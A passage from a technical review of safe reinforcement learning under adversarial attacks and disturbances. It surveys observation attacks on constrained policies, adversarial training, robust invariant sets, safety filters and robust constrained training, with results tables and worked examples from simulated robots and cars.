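Other algorithms share PPO-Lagrangian's weakness. Liu and colleagues also attacked FOCOPS, SAC-Lagrangian and constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO), a method that reuses stored experience and does not use policy gradients. Each cell of the table gives the cost without an attack, under the maximum-cost attack and under the maximum-reward attack.

| Algorithm | Car-Run | Car-Circle |
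|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.2 / 184 / 184 | 1.3 / 39 / 89 |
| FOCOPS | 0.0 / 27 / 25 | 0.0 / 31 / 49 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.2 / 73 / 22 | 0.9 / 93 / 35 |
| CVPO | 0.0 / 23 / 14 | 0.0 / 98 / 52 |

The SAC-Lagrangian figures are for a randomness weight $\alpha$ of 0.01. Making the policy more random by raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 did not make it harder to steer, and the cost under the maximum-cost attack rose to 168 on Car-Run and 113 on Car-Circle.

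Attacks affected FOCOPS and CVPO far less than PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Run. FOCOPS and CVPO also earned less reward without an attack (509 and 530, compared with 561), so their cars probably drove further below the speed limit. Fan and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Their slower FOCOPS cars incurred no cost at bounds of up to 0.10 and a cost of 29 to 68 at 0.20, where a faster PPO-Lagrangian car's cost reached 257. But at 0.05 even the faster car's cost was only 1.9, so the zero costs at small bounds are weak evidence of how the slower cars would perform under stronger attacks.

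### A bound based on smoothness

An adversary who corrupts a policy's observations has less influence if the policy reacts only slightly to small changes in them. Let $L$ be a number such that changing the observation by a distance $x$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Lx$ in total variation distance. A smaller $L$ means a smoother policy. Liu and colleagues use $L$ to bound the harm in a three-step argument.

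1. A false observation within $\epsilon$ changes the action probabilities by at most $2L\epsilon$, summed over all actions.
2. Let $C_{\max}$ be the largest cost of a single step, and $p$ the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The expected future cost of any action is then at most $C_{\max}\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$, so a single false observation adds at most $2L\epsilon$ times this amount.
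3. For an attack that lasts the whole episode, $\pi\circ\nu$ counts as a new policy, and CPO's error bound limits how far its cost can be from that of $\pi$.

For a policy that meets its limit without an attack, the result is

$$J_C(\pi\circ\nu)\le d+2L\epsilon\,C_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $C_{\max}=1$, the first bracket is $100+1{,}980=2{,}080$ and the second is at least 99. The permitted excess over the limit is therefore at least $0.1\times2{,}080\times99\approx20{,}600$, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Replacing the 4 with a 2, as the derivation allows, still gives about 10,800. $L\epsilon$ would have to be at most about 0.0025, a twentieth of its value here, for the permitted excess to fall below 100.

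Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it equals $d$ when $\epsilon$ or $L$ is zero, but it is useless for realistic perturbations. They also conclude from the term $p$ that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but at $\gamma=0.99$, raising $p$ from 0 to 1 increases the second bracket only from 99 to 100. The formula is mainly useful for suggesting that training should aim for smoother policies.

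### Training under attack

The defence that Liu and colleagues propose is adversarial training, which applies the cost limit to the policy's behaviour under attack:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi\circ\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi\circ\nu)\le d$$

One round of training has four steps.

1. The agent collects episodes while the adversary corrupts its observations.
2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy and the multiplier from these episodes, so the multiplier responds to the cost under attack.
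3. The algorithm updates the two $Q$ networks, which the adversary needs and ordinary PPO does not provide.
4. The adversary adapts to the new policy, and its bound $\epsilon$ grows a little until it reaches its final value. A full-strength adversary at the start could stop the agent from exploring.

In theory, a policy that meets the limit under the exact maximum-cost attack meets it under every attack within the same bound. The table shows each trained policy's reward without an attack ("Reward"), followed by its costs under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

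| Task | Ordinary training: reward | Trained on maximum-cost: reward, costs | Trained on maximum-reward: reward, costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506, 0.0 / 0.0 | 498, 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263, 3.0 / 13.5 | 226, 3.6 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615, 2.2 / 5.3 | 596, 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270, 1.4 / 9.0 | 275, 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310, 0.9 / 11.2 | 358, 6.8 / 2.4 |
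| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122, 1.9 / 9.0 | 123, 5.7 / 3.0 |

On Car-Run the cost under attack fell from 184 to almost nothing, and on Ant-Run from as much as 121 to at most 5.3. Training on random noise was far less effective. It reduced the cost under random noise on Car-Run from 17 to 1, but the maximum-cost attack still produced a cost of 184.

The theoretical guarantee did not hold in practice, however. Policies trained on the maximum-cost attack kept costs below 5 under that attack on every task, but their costs exceeded 5 under the maximum-reward attack on five of the six. The gradient search evidently missed the worst observations during training. Policies trained on the maximum-reward attack did better overall, with costs above 5 on three tasks and never above 6.8.

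Robust training reduced reward in the undisturbed environment by about 10% on Car-Run, 40% on Car-Circle and half or more on Drone-Circle. A robust policy has to stay far enough from the boundary that a false observation cannot lead it across, so it leaves most of its cost limit unused when the observations are correct. The Circle tasks give the most reward near or beyond the boundary, which may be why reward fell more on them. Attacking the agent throughout data collection also takes computing time, and Liu and colleagues warn that training could become unstable in more complex problems.

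### Attacks without access to the policy

Maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks require the policy's network and critics, which an outsider would rarely have. Fan and colleagues showed that recordings of safe behaviour can be enough. Their adversary starts with 20 recorded episodes and a simulator of the task, and trains three models of its own:

- a score that separates the states in the recordings from those a learner reaches in the simulator, as a stand-in for the unknown cost;
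- a substitute policy, which is that learner once it has trained to keep the score low;
- a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each step, the adversary looks for a perturbed observation that would make the substitute policy choose an action whose predicted next observation has a high score. It then feeds that perturbed observation to the real policy.

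At the largest bound shown for each task, the attack raised the cost from 1.1 to 125 on Car-Circle and from 0.1 to 257 on Car-Run. In a driving simulator it raised the cost from 0.01 to 12, while the reward fell by only 4%. It beat random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and bound. Recordings of a different policy on the same task worked about as well as recordings of the policy under attack.

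Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The adversary altered the numbers that the camera software passed to the policy but did not change the camera image. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random noise of the same size. The attack was not very stealthy, but it showed that the problem also occurs outside simulators.

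### Defences against new attacks

An alternative to adversarial training is to penalise the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities on true and corrupted observations. This encourages smoothness, which improves the theoretical bound. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead makes similar actions a constraint, with separate Lagrange multipliers for this constraint and for collision risk.

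Liu and colleagues found the KL penalty unreliable. The ant could not learn the circle task at all when the penalty was combined with the maximum-cost or maximum-reward attack. They explain that these attacks select observations that lead to high reward, and the penalty then trains the policy to respond to them as it does in less rewarding situations.

Fan and colleagues retested policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The table shows the policies' costs under the new attack at a bound of 0.10.

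| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| KL penalty, action-difference attack | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| KL penalty, maximum-cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training gave little protection here, but the KL penalty with the maximum-cost attack gave a lot. The penalty also lowered the attack-free reward on Drone-Run from 1,137 to 553.

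But the adversarially trained policies were tested on larger perturbations than they were trained on, with a bound twice as large for the car and four times as large for the drone. Each entry also comes from a single trained policy. On Drone-Run, the adversarially trained policies look worse than the ordinary one partly because the attack was weak against the ordinary policy. In a smaller test, random noise of the same size gave the ordinary policy a cost of 129, about twice its cost under the attack.

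The result also does not establish that the KL penalty is the better defence, since policies with the same kind of training had done badly against a different attack. Under Liu and colleagues' own maximum-cost attack, at half the bound, those policies had an average cost of 91 on Car-Circle.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, found the same with attacks linked over time. Their adversary limits how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next, and loosens this limit as the attack goes on. They tested policies trained on the maximum-cost attack with a simulated ball. In the circle task, the policies had a cost of 8.6 under that attack and 25 under the linked attack. In the running task, the cost rose from 4.6 to 29.

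In response, Xu and colleagues train a critic to predict the highest future cost that corrupted observations could cause:

$$\underline Q_C(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[C(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}\underline Q_C(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\Omega(s')$ contains every action that the policy might take in the next state $s'$ if an adversary altered its observation within the bound. The critic accounts for all such attacks without simulating any of them, although computing $\Omega$ for a neural network requires an approximation. Two further constraints make the sequence of rewards hard for an adversary to predict.

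This method reduced the ball's costs under the linked attack to 3.8 and 1.6. Without the worst-case critic they were 17.5 and 27.6, so the critic accounts for most of the improvement. Under the maximum-cost attack, however, the method had higher costs than adversarial training on all four tasks. For the ball on the circle task, the cost was 15.6, compared with 8.6 for adversarial training. The maximum-cost attack also raised the cost of an ordinary car on the circle task to 26, while the linked attack raised it only to 2.7, so the linked attack is not the worst case.

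Testing a policy against a list of attacks cannot rule out that a stronger attack would succeed. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) set the more demanding goal of certifying that no sequence of bounded perturbations breaks a safety constraint within a fixed number of steps. Certifying safety against random sensor noise is a separate, easier problem. Applied work still relies on empirical tests. Yan (2024) compared six training approaches for controlling fuel use in a hybrid car with corrupted battery and speed readings, and found that all six could still solve the task.

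### Several agents, and monitoring the cost

Constrained training for teams of agents has the same weakness. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, corrupt the observations of only some agents. Their adversary first chooses the most harmful joint action for those agents, assuming that the others respond in the way that most reduces cost, and then looks for false observations that produce that action.

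In a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, the attack on three of them raised the cost of a multi-agent version of CPO from 66 to 130 and the reward from 526 to 538. Random noise raised the cost to 129 but lowered the reward to 497. Against a multi-agent PPO-Lagrangian method, random noise caused no cost and the attack caused a cost of 21.

Zhu and colleagues extend the smoothness bound to $m$ compromised agents. For a single step, the bound grows with $m^2$ but only in proportion to $\epsilon$, so they suggest that compromising more agents may do more harm than enlarging the perturbation. The measured costs grew more slowly than the bound. For the multi-agent CPO, the cost rose by 40 with one compromised agent, 60 with two and 64 with three.

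Because the reward can stay normal or even rise during these attacks, Zhu and colleagues recommend monitoring cost as well, for example by comparing the critic's predicted cost with the cost the agents incur. This would detect many attacks that reward monitoring misses. But it requires a cost signal that still works after deployment, and it can raise an alarm only once costs have begun to rise. That may be early enough if a car drifts over its speed limit, but it is too late if the first violation is a collision.

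## Adversarial forces and the states from which safety can be kept

A force can push an agent into danger even when its observations are correct and its actions are sensible. Whether the agent can recover depends on where it was and how fast it was moving when the push began. Many methods for this kind of disturbance therefore replace the limit on expected cost with a state-wise safety constraint.

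### Safe now and safe for ever

Let $h(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to a wall, that is negative in unacceptable states. State-wise safety requires $h(s_t)\ge0$ at every step $t$. The states with $h(s)\ge0$ form the safe set, but from some of them a later violation is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall one metre away is still in the safe set, but no action can prevent the crash.

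An invariant set contains only states from which some policy can keep the safety margin from ever becoming negative. A robust invariant set contains only states from which some policy can do this against every disturbance within a stated bound. Outside the largest robust invariant set, the worst disturbance within that bound eventually causes a violation whatever the agent does.

The usual cost signal does not mark the lost states, because it is zero throughout the safe set.

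### Braking before a wall

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a double integrator, a point that moves along a line and whose controller sets its acceleration. With position $x$, velocity $v$, action $a$ and disturbance $w$, it follows

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.005\,v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+0.005\,(a_t+w_t)$$

The action lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance between −0.5 and 0.5. Both position and velocity must stay between −2 and 2, so position 2 is in effect a wall.

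A point moving at speed $v$ with deceleration $b$ needs a distance of about $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. Without a disturbance, full braking gives $b=1$, so the braking distance at speed 1 is 0.5. The worst disturbance pushes towards the wall and reduces $b$ to 0.5, which doubles the distance to 1. A point that starts braking at position 1.3 stops at 1.8 without the disturbance. With it, the point would need until 2.3 to stop, so it hits the wall. At speed 1, the disturbance makes all positions between 1 and 1.5 unsafe.

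Given these braking distances, the invariant set covers about five sixths of the safe set, and the robust invariant set covers about two thirds. Li and colleagues trained neural networks to find both sets, and the learned boundaries matched the true ones well.

### Safety as a game between two players

The safety value function measures how close the agent will come to a violation. It treats safety as a game in which the policy $\pi$ tries to keep the smallest future margin high and an adversary $\mu$, which chooses the disturbance, tries to make it low:

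$$V_h^*(s)=\max_\pi\min_\mu\min_{t\ge0}h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

The largest robust invariant set consists of the states with $V_h^*(s)\ge0$. At position 1.3 and speed 1, the current margin is 0.7, the value without a disturbance is 0.2, and the value under the worst disturbance is −0.3. $V_h^*$ takes a minimum over time, whereas expected cost takes a sum, so safe steps cannot offset an unsafe one in $V_h^*$.

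The smallest margin from now on is either the current one or the smallest one after the next step, so the function satisfies

$$V_h^*(s)=\min\left\{h(s),\ \max_a\min_w V_h^*(s')\right\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The adversary chooses after seeing the action, which gives it an advantage. Repeatedly applying this equation to an arbitrary first guess need not lead to the right answer, so Li and colleagues add a discount factor $\gamma_h$:

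$$V_h(s)=(1-\gamma_h)\,h(s)+\gamma_h\min\left\{h(s),\ \max_a\min_w V_h(s')\right\}$$

Each application of this version shrinks the error by at least the factor $\gamma_h$, and its solution approaches $V_h^*$ as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1.

For any smaller $\gamma_h$, the solution overestimates safety because it gives some weight to present margins even when a violation is coming. At $\gamma_h=0.99$, position 1.3 at speed 1 has a discounted value of about 0.32 under the worst disturbance, so a learner would classify this lost state as safe. The value is negative only when $\gamma_h$ exceeds about 0.997. The right setting depends on the number of steps between the point of no return and the violation, which is about 180 here.

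Li and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, alternately evaluating and improving a policy finds the largest robust invariant set. The estimated set never shrinks during this process.

### SAC-RIS

The policy that maximises the safety value stays as far as possible from every boundary and ignores reward. To earn reward as well, an agent can take any action that keeps it inside the robust invariant set. SAC-RIS (soft actor-critic with robust invariant set) learns the set, the adversary and a reward-seeking policy together.

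1. The agent acts with its task policy $\pi$ while the adversary $\mu$ applies disturbances. The algorithm stores each transition with its reward and safety margin.
2. A safety critic $Q_h(s,a,w)$ learns the discounted safety value from the stored data.
3. A separate safety policy learns actions that raise $Q_h$, and the adversary learns disturbances that lower it.
4. Two ordinary critics learn the future reward under the adversary's disturbances.
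5. The task policy learns to maximise reward subject to $Q_h(s,a,\mu(s))\ge0$.

The last step still uses a Lagrange multiplier. With $\alpha$ as SAC's weight on randomness, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a,\mu(s))-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+\lambda\,Q_h(s,a,\mu(s))\right]$$

The multiplier here weights the worst future margin, rather than expected future cost as in SAC-Lagrangian. The constraint should hold in every state, but a single $\lambda$ still responds to the average of $Q_h$ over the stored states, so large margins in some states can offset negative values in others.

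A companion paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023), replaces the single multiplier with a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. In states outside the estimated safe set, the multiplier approaches a fixed maximum, so the policy concentrates on safety. The algorithm, DRAC, trains a second adversary to reduce reward.

### The cart-pole and quadrotor tests

Li and colleagues tested SAC-RIS on two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart had to reach a target quickly while keeping the pole on top of it within 0.2 radians of upright. The control force lay between −1 and 1 and the disturbing force between −0.5 and 0.5. In the second, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5. The disturbance acted on the motor thrusts and again had half the range of the control.

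The comparison included SAC-Lagrangian and reachable actor-critic (RAC), a state-wise method that learns an invariant set but assumes no disturbances. Each algorithm had five training seeds. Under attack, SAC-RIS learned policies with no violations on either task, while the other two algorithms violated the constraints substantially. On the cart-pole, those two also lost reward because the pole fell. Without the adversary, SAC-RIS had no violations and earned about as much reward as the others.

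RAC's constraint applies to every state, so averaging cost over an episode cannot explain why it failed. RAC and SAC-Lagrangian had both trained without an adversary. Testing a SAC-Lagrangian agent trained with one would have helped to separate the effect of averaging cost from the effect of training without an adversary.

The attacks came from the adversary that SAC-RIS had trained against, so its results are weak evidence of safety against every disturbance within the bound. The attacks were not designed for the competitors, and tailored ones might have done even more damage. The comparison also did not include CPO or a projection method, so it does not establish how they would perform.

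*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* partly addresses the concern about a familiar opponent. It tests policies on the cart-pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, using adversaries trained against DRAC. SAC-RIS stayed safe against both the adversary that attacked safety and the one that attacked reward. SAC-Lagrangian and RAC were safe without disturbances but not under attack.

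The same experiments suggest that training against an adversary is not enough on its own to keep a policy safe. One competing method trained its policy against an adversary and included a reward bonus for staying safe, but had no explicit safety constraint. The policy violated the limits heavily even without disturbances.

### A joint value for reward and safety

SAC-RIS uses a multiplier to balance two separate critics. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, instead combine reward and safety in one value function. A Bellman operator is the rule that updates a value from the values of the next states. Their joint version gives

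$$Q_J(s,a,w)=(1-\gamma)\min\{R,\,Kh(s)\}+\gamma\min\left\{R+\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}\min_{w'}Q_J(s',a',w')\right],\ K\,Q_h^\pi(s,a,w)\right\}$$

where $Q_h^\pi$ is the safety value of the current policy and $K$ is a scaling factor. The second term usually dominates because $\gamma$ is close to 1. It caps the future reward at $K$ times the safety value, so no amount of reward can make up for a negative safety value.

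The choice of $K$ can affect which action the agent chooses, even among safe ones. Suppose three actions lead to future rewards of 100, 60 and 40, with safety values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. At $K=100$ the second terms are −10, 10 and 20, so the agent chooses the third action, although the second is also safe and leads to more reward. At $K=1{,}000$ the second terms are −100, 60 and 40, so the agent chooses the second action.

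Rao and colleagues prove that, in finite problems and under further assumptions about the learning process, the method finds the best safe policy if $K$ is at least

$$\frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that the permitted policies can have within the robust invariant set. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the required value is 1,010. It grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero, which is a problem because the most rewarding safe behaviour is often close to the boundary.

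They computed exact solutions for a double integrator without disturbances. At $K=20{,}000$ the joint method matched the best safe policy. At $K=10{,}000$ it lost 0.54 in average value, more than the 0.30 lost by a simple rule that chooses the safe action with the highest unconstrained value. None of these policies violated the constraint.

The two parts of the joint value also depend on each other, because a small change in $Q_J$ can change the policy and with it the safety value. The safety critic therefore has to learn faster than the joint critic. In JointSAC, the neural-network version, the safety critic's learning rate is twice the joint critic's.

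### Lagrangian and projection methods under attack

Rao and colleagues tested JointSAC on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary pushes the robot's torso. In three of them the robot must not fall. The other eight use velocity-limited robots from Safety Gymnasium, which the adversary can also push over the speed limit. They compared JointSAC with methods including PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and PCPO, all with a cost limit of zero, as well as a run-time safety filter. They trained each method with five seeds and tested it for 300 episodes per seed. The table gives the average reward for seven tasks, with the cost in brackets.

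| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | PCPO | Safety filter | JointSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) | 1,374 (0.00) | 1,170 (0.00) | 3,267 (0.03) |
| Inverted pendulum | 506 (0.60) | 1,000 (0.00) | 35 (1.00) | 1,000 (0.00) | 999 (0.00) |
| Walker | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) | 850 (0.01) | 973 (0.00) | 2,870 (0.00) |
| Ant velocity | 63 (1.03) | 582 (0.97) | −2,916 (0.38) | 633 (0.00) | 941 (0.00) |
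| Half-cheetah velocity | 2,296 (0.36) | 1,687 (0.47) | 422 (0.00) | 1,152 (0.00) | 2,238 (0.00) |
| Hopper velocity | 1,274 (4.11) | 1,027 (0.00) | 1,039 (0.01) | 1,001 (0.00) | 1,329 (0.02) |
| Walker velocity | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) | 829 (0.11) | 576 (0.21) | 2,057 (0.02) |

JointSAC's average cost stayed at or below 0.03 on all 11 tasks. PCPO also had low costs on most tasks, but it usually received little reward, and its ant walked backwards.

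In the first three tasks, a fall adds a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 0.97 on the hopper means that the robot fell in about 97% of episodes. The usual limit of 25 would have allowed this. Only one of the 55 averages in the full results exceeds that limit, a cost of 153 for PPO-Lagrangian on another half-cheetah task. The spread across seeds suggests that a single failed run, with a cost of about 760, accounts for nearly all of that average.

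Unlike the competitors in Li and colleagues' tests, the Lagrangian and projection methods here also trained against an adversary, so lack of exposure to attacks cannot explain their failures. The adversary minimised the same penalised objective that the policy maximised. But while the multiplier is small, such an adversary mainly attacks reward, so training against it may have prepared the policies poorly for attacks on safety.

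JointSAC also had the advantage of learning from a continuous safety margin, whereas the cost signal only counts violations. It benefited from tuning as well, since Rao and colleagues chose the largest $K$ for each task that caused neither violations nor unstable training. They do not specify which adversary attacked each finished policy, so some methods may have faced better-matched attacks than others. The results are good evidence for combining an adversary with a state-wise objective, but they do not isolate the effect of the joint value function.

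### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the task policy unchanged and checks each of its actions at run time. Chow and colleagues' safety layer corrects actions similarly, but it uses a critic trained in the nominal environment. A robust filter uses a safety value computed for the worst disturbance within the bound.

The least-restrictive filter accepts the task policy's action if the next state will still have a non-negative safety value under every permitted disturbance. Otherwise, it substitutes the action of a fallback policy trained only for safety. A barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gradually. It chooses the action closest to the proposed one, $a_{\text{task}}$, that does not let the safety value fall too fast:

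$$\min_a\ \lVert a-a_{\text{task}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_w Q_h(s,a,w)\ge\beta\left(V_h(s)\right)$$

where $\beta(V)$ is at most $V$. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove that with the exact safety value this problem always has a solution inside the largest robust invariant set. The fallback action is one of the actions that satisfy the constraint.

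Suppose the task policy in the double integrator always accelerates towards the wall. At speed 1, the least-restrictive filter does nothing until the point is almost at position 1, and then brakes fully. A barrier filter with $\beta(V)=0.99V$ requires half of full braking at position 0.5 and 90% at position 0.9. A small error in the learned boundary affects the barrier filter less, because the point is already slowing down when it reaches the boundary.

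Oh and colleagues compared the two filters on a simulated four-legged robot. An adversary could push any point on the torso in any direction with up to 50 newtons, and a trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the barrier filter, 38% with the least-restrictive filter and 16% with no filter. The least-restrictive filter also chattered, or switched rapidly between the two policies, and the robot made little progress.

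The barrier filter achieved its perfect score against an attack that it anticipated. To save computation, the filter considers only the disturbance that a trained network predicts to be worst, and the same network attacked the robot in the test. Even for that attack, 50 safe trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

### Pushes, people and opponents

Tests on physical robots suggest that filters can also handle disturbances that don't come from a trained adversary. In *MAGICS* (2024), a person tugged a four-legged robot from different angles, and the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds, although the force peaked above 120 newtons.

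Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a filter without a worst-case adversary. Their critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within the next 25 steps, or half a second. The robot completed more episodes with this filter than with one that looks only one step ahead, and PPO without a filter did worst. Success fell for all three methods as random pushes became more frequent. Looking 50 steps ahead tended to worsen results, because the longer prediction was harder to learn and could make the filter too cautious.

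Their filter uses several critics and makes a smaller correction when the critics disagree. This avoids large corrections based on unreliable gradients, but the critics disagree most in unfamiliar states, and a disturbance is likely to push the robot into one. To compensate, the filter bases its safety estimate on the most pessimistic critics.

Keeping a robot safe may not be enough for it to complete its task. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot had to jump a 25 cm gap while an adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. A filter designed only to avoid failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A filter that also aimed to get the robot to the far side often succeeded, but did not require it to stay safe after landing. Over 1,000 episodes, a filter that required a safe crossing, a safe landing and continued safety did much better than both.

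Another agent can also act as a disturbance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, point out that a policy may meet its cost limit against its training opponents but exceed it against a new one. They tested this in a game where a four-legged robot tries to cross an opponent's line and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, a task policy trained and deployed with a robust filter had the highest win rate, ahead of eight other safe reinforcement learning methods. In tests against a person, a robot trained with CPO collided with its opponent while attacking.

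Using the same filter in training and deployment matters because the policy can then learn how the filter changes its actions. Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not worsen a player's outcome at equilibrium if both players use only safe strategies. However, a real opponent may use unsafe ones, and learned filters are imperfect.

### What the guarantee depends on

A robust invariant set protects only against disturbances within the chosen bound. In the double integrator, a point at position 0.9 and speed 1 is safe against disturbances of up to 0.5. A disturbance of 0.8 leaves a deceleration of only 0.2, so the point needs a distance of 2.5 to stop and hits the wall.

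Designing for the larger disturbance reduces the robust invariant set from about 67% of the safe set to 42%. At a disturbance bound of 1, the invariant set is empty because the adversary can cancel any braking. Rao and colleagues found a similar limit. They chose the strength of the pushes separately for each task, and stronger pushes caused many violations for every algorithm, including JointSAC.

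Some disturbances are also hard to describe as a bounded force. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) extends adversarial safety training to systems whose dynamics and disturbances are hard to specify explicitly. According to the paper, such training can oscillate as the policy and the adversary keep adapting to each other. If the adversary is weak when training stops, the safety value will be too high.

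The proofs assume exact safety values, which neural networks only approximate. An error near the boundary can make the agent treat a state as safe when safety can no longer be kept from it, and a trained adversary may miss the worst disturbance. Oh and colleagues prove only that their practical filter withstands disturbance policies close to the learned one, provided that the learned policy is the worst in its neighbourhood. They suggest checking learned filters statistically, or simulating the next few moments before each action.

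The filter also requires the true state. If a corrupted sensor reports position 0.9 when the point is at 1.3, the filter will compute a positive safety value for a state from which safety can no longer be kept. Rao and colleagues list full observation of the state among their assumptions.

These methods also do not keep the agent safe while it learns. SAC-RIS caused considerable violations during training, and Li and colleagues advise training it only in a simulator. The learned set is then correct for the simulator under the chosen disturbances, so the disturbance bound must also cover any difference between the simulator and the real robot.

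## Changed dynamics, random noise and robust constrained training

Loads get heavier, joints wear out and floors become slippery without an opponent choosing these changes, which often last a whole episode or longer. If designers can estimate how large the changes might be, they can aim to train a policy that keeps the cost within its limit in every environment in that range.

### Keeping the limit for every kernel in a set

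The uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ contains the transition kernels against which a method tries to keep the limit. The robust constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}J^P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_C^P(\pi)\le d$$

where $J^P$ and $J_C^P$ are the expected reward and cost under kernel $P$. The worst kernel for reward is often not the worst for cost. For a robot with a speed limit, a headwind lowers the reward and a tailwind raises the cost. The problem is therefore pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for both winds at once.

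The worst kernel also depends on the policy. Suppose the set for the two-action problem contains the training road, the wet road (where going fast has an accident probability of 0.3) and the fast traffic (where the probability is 0.2 for going slow and 0.1 for going fast). A policy that goes fast with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $0.3p$ on the wet road and $0.2-0.1p$ in traffic. The worst case changes from traffic to the wet road as $p$ rises above 0.5. The lowest worst-case cost is 0.15, at $p=0.5$, so no policy meets the original limit of 0.05 under every kernel in this set.

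### How designers choose the set

The simplest uncertainty set is a short list of simulators with altered physical parameters. Another common choice is the set of all transition kernels within some distance of the nominal one, measured, for example, by KL divergence.

Many methods also assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case can combine next-state probabilities freely across states and actions. In the two-action problem, it could then combine the wet road with the fast traffic. The cost would be $0.2+0.1p$, and the lowest worst-case cost would rise from 0.15 to 0.2. In return, the worst-case future cost satisfies a simple recursion:

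$$Q_C(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\max_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\left[V_C(s')\right]$$

For a fixed policy, applying this rule repeatedly leads to the right answer, because each application multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* uses a set for which the maximum has a closed form. The next-state probabilities may differ from the nominal ones by any vector of length at most $\beta$ whose entries sum to zero. If the formula ignores the fact that probabilities cannot be negative, solving the recursion gives

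$$\max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_C^P(\pi)=J_C(\pi)+\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}\,\kappa(V_C^\pi)$$

where $J_C$ and $V_C^\pi$ are nominal values, and $\kappa$ is the square root of the summed squared deviations of $V_C^\pi$ from its average over all states. For this set, the robust limit is just a stricter limit whose margin depends on the policy. The margin is small if all states lead to similar future costs, and large if some states are far more dangerous than others.

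### Altered robots: the 2020 experiments

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) examines how changes in the environment affect an agent's ability to satisfy its constraints. The researchers knew of no earlier study of this question. They first trained a non-robust constrained policy on each of ten simulated tasks, using a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. They then froze each policy and changed a physical parameter, such as the length of the pole. With larger changes, reward generally fell and constraint violations grew.

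They proposed two objectives. The first, robust return, robust constraint (R3C), is the robust constrained problem above. The second, robust constraint (RC), uses the worst case only for cost and maximises the nominal reward.

For each task, the uncertainty set consisted of three altered simulators. The agent acted only in the nominal simulator, but at each step the altered ones computed the next state that the same action would have produced. The cost critic learned from whichever of these next states had the highest cost and, under R3C, the reward critic learned from the one with the lowest reward. A Lagrange multiplier rose or fell with the worst-case cost estimate.

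The main test covered six tasks, with five training seeds each and nine or ten parameter values that the agents had not trained on. The table gives the average reward, out of a possible 1,000, and the average excess over the cost limit. D4PG and DMPO are the two base algorithms.

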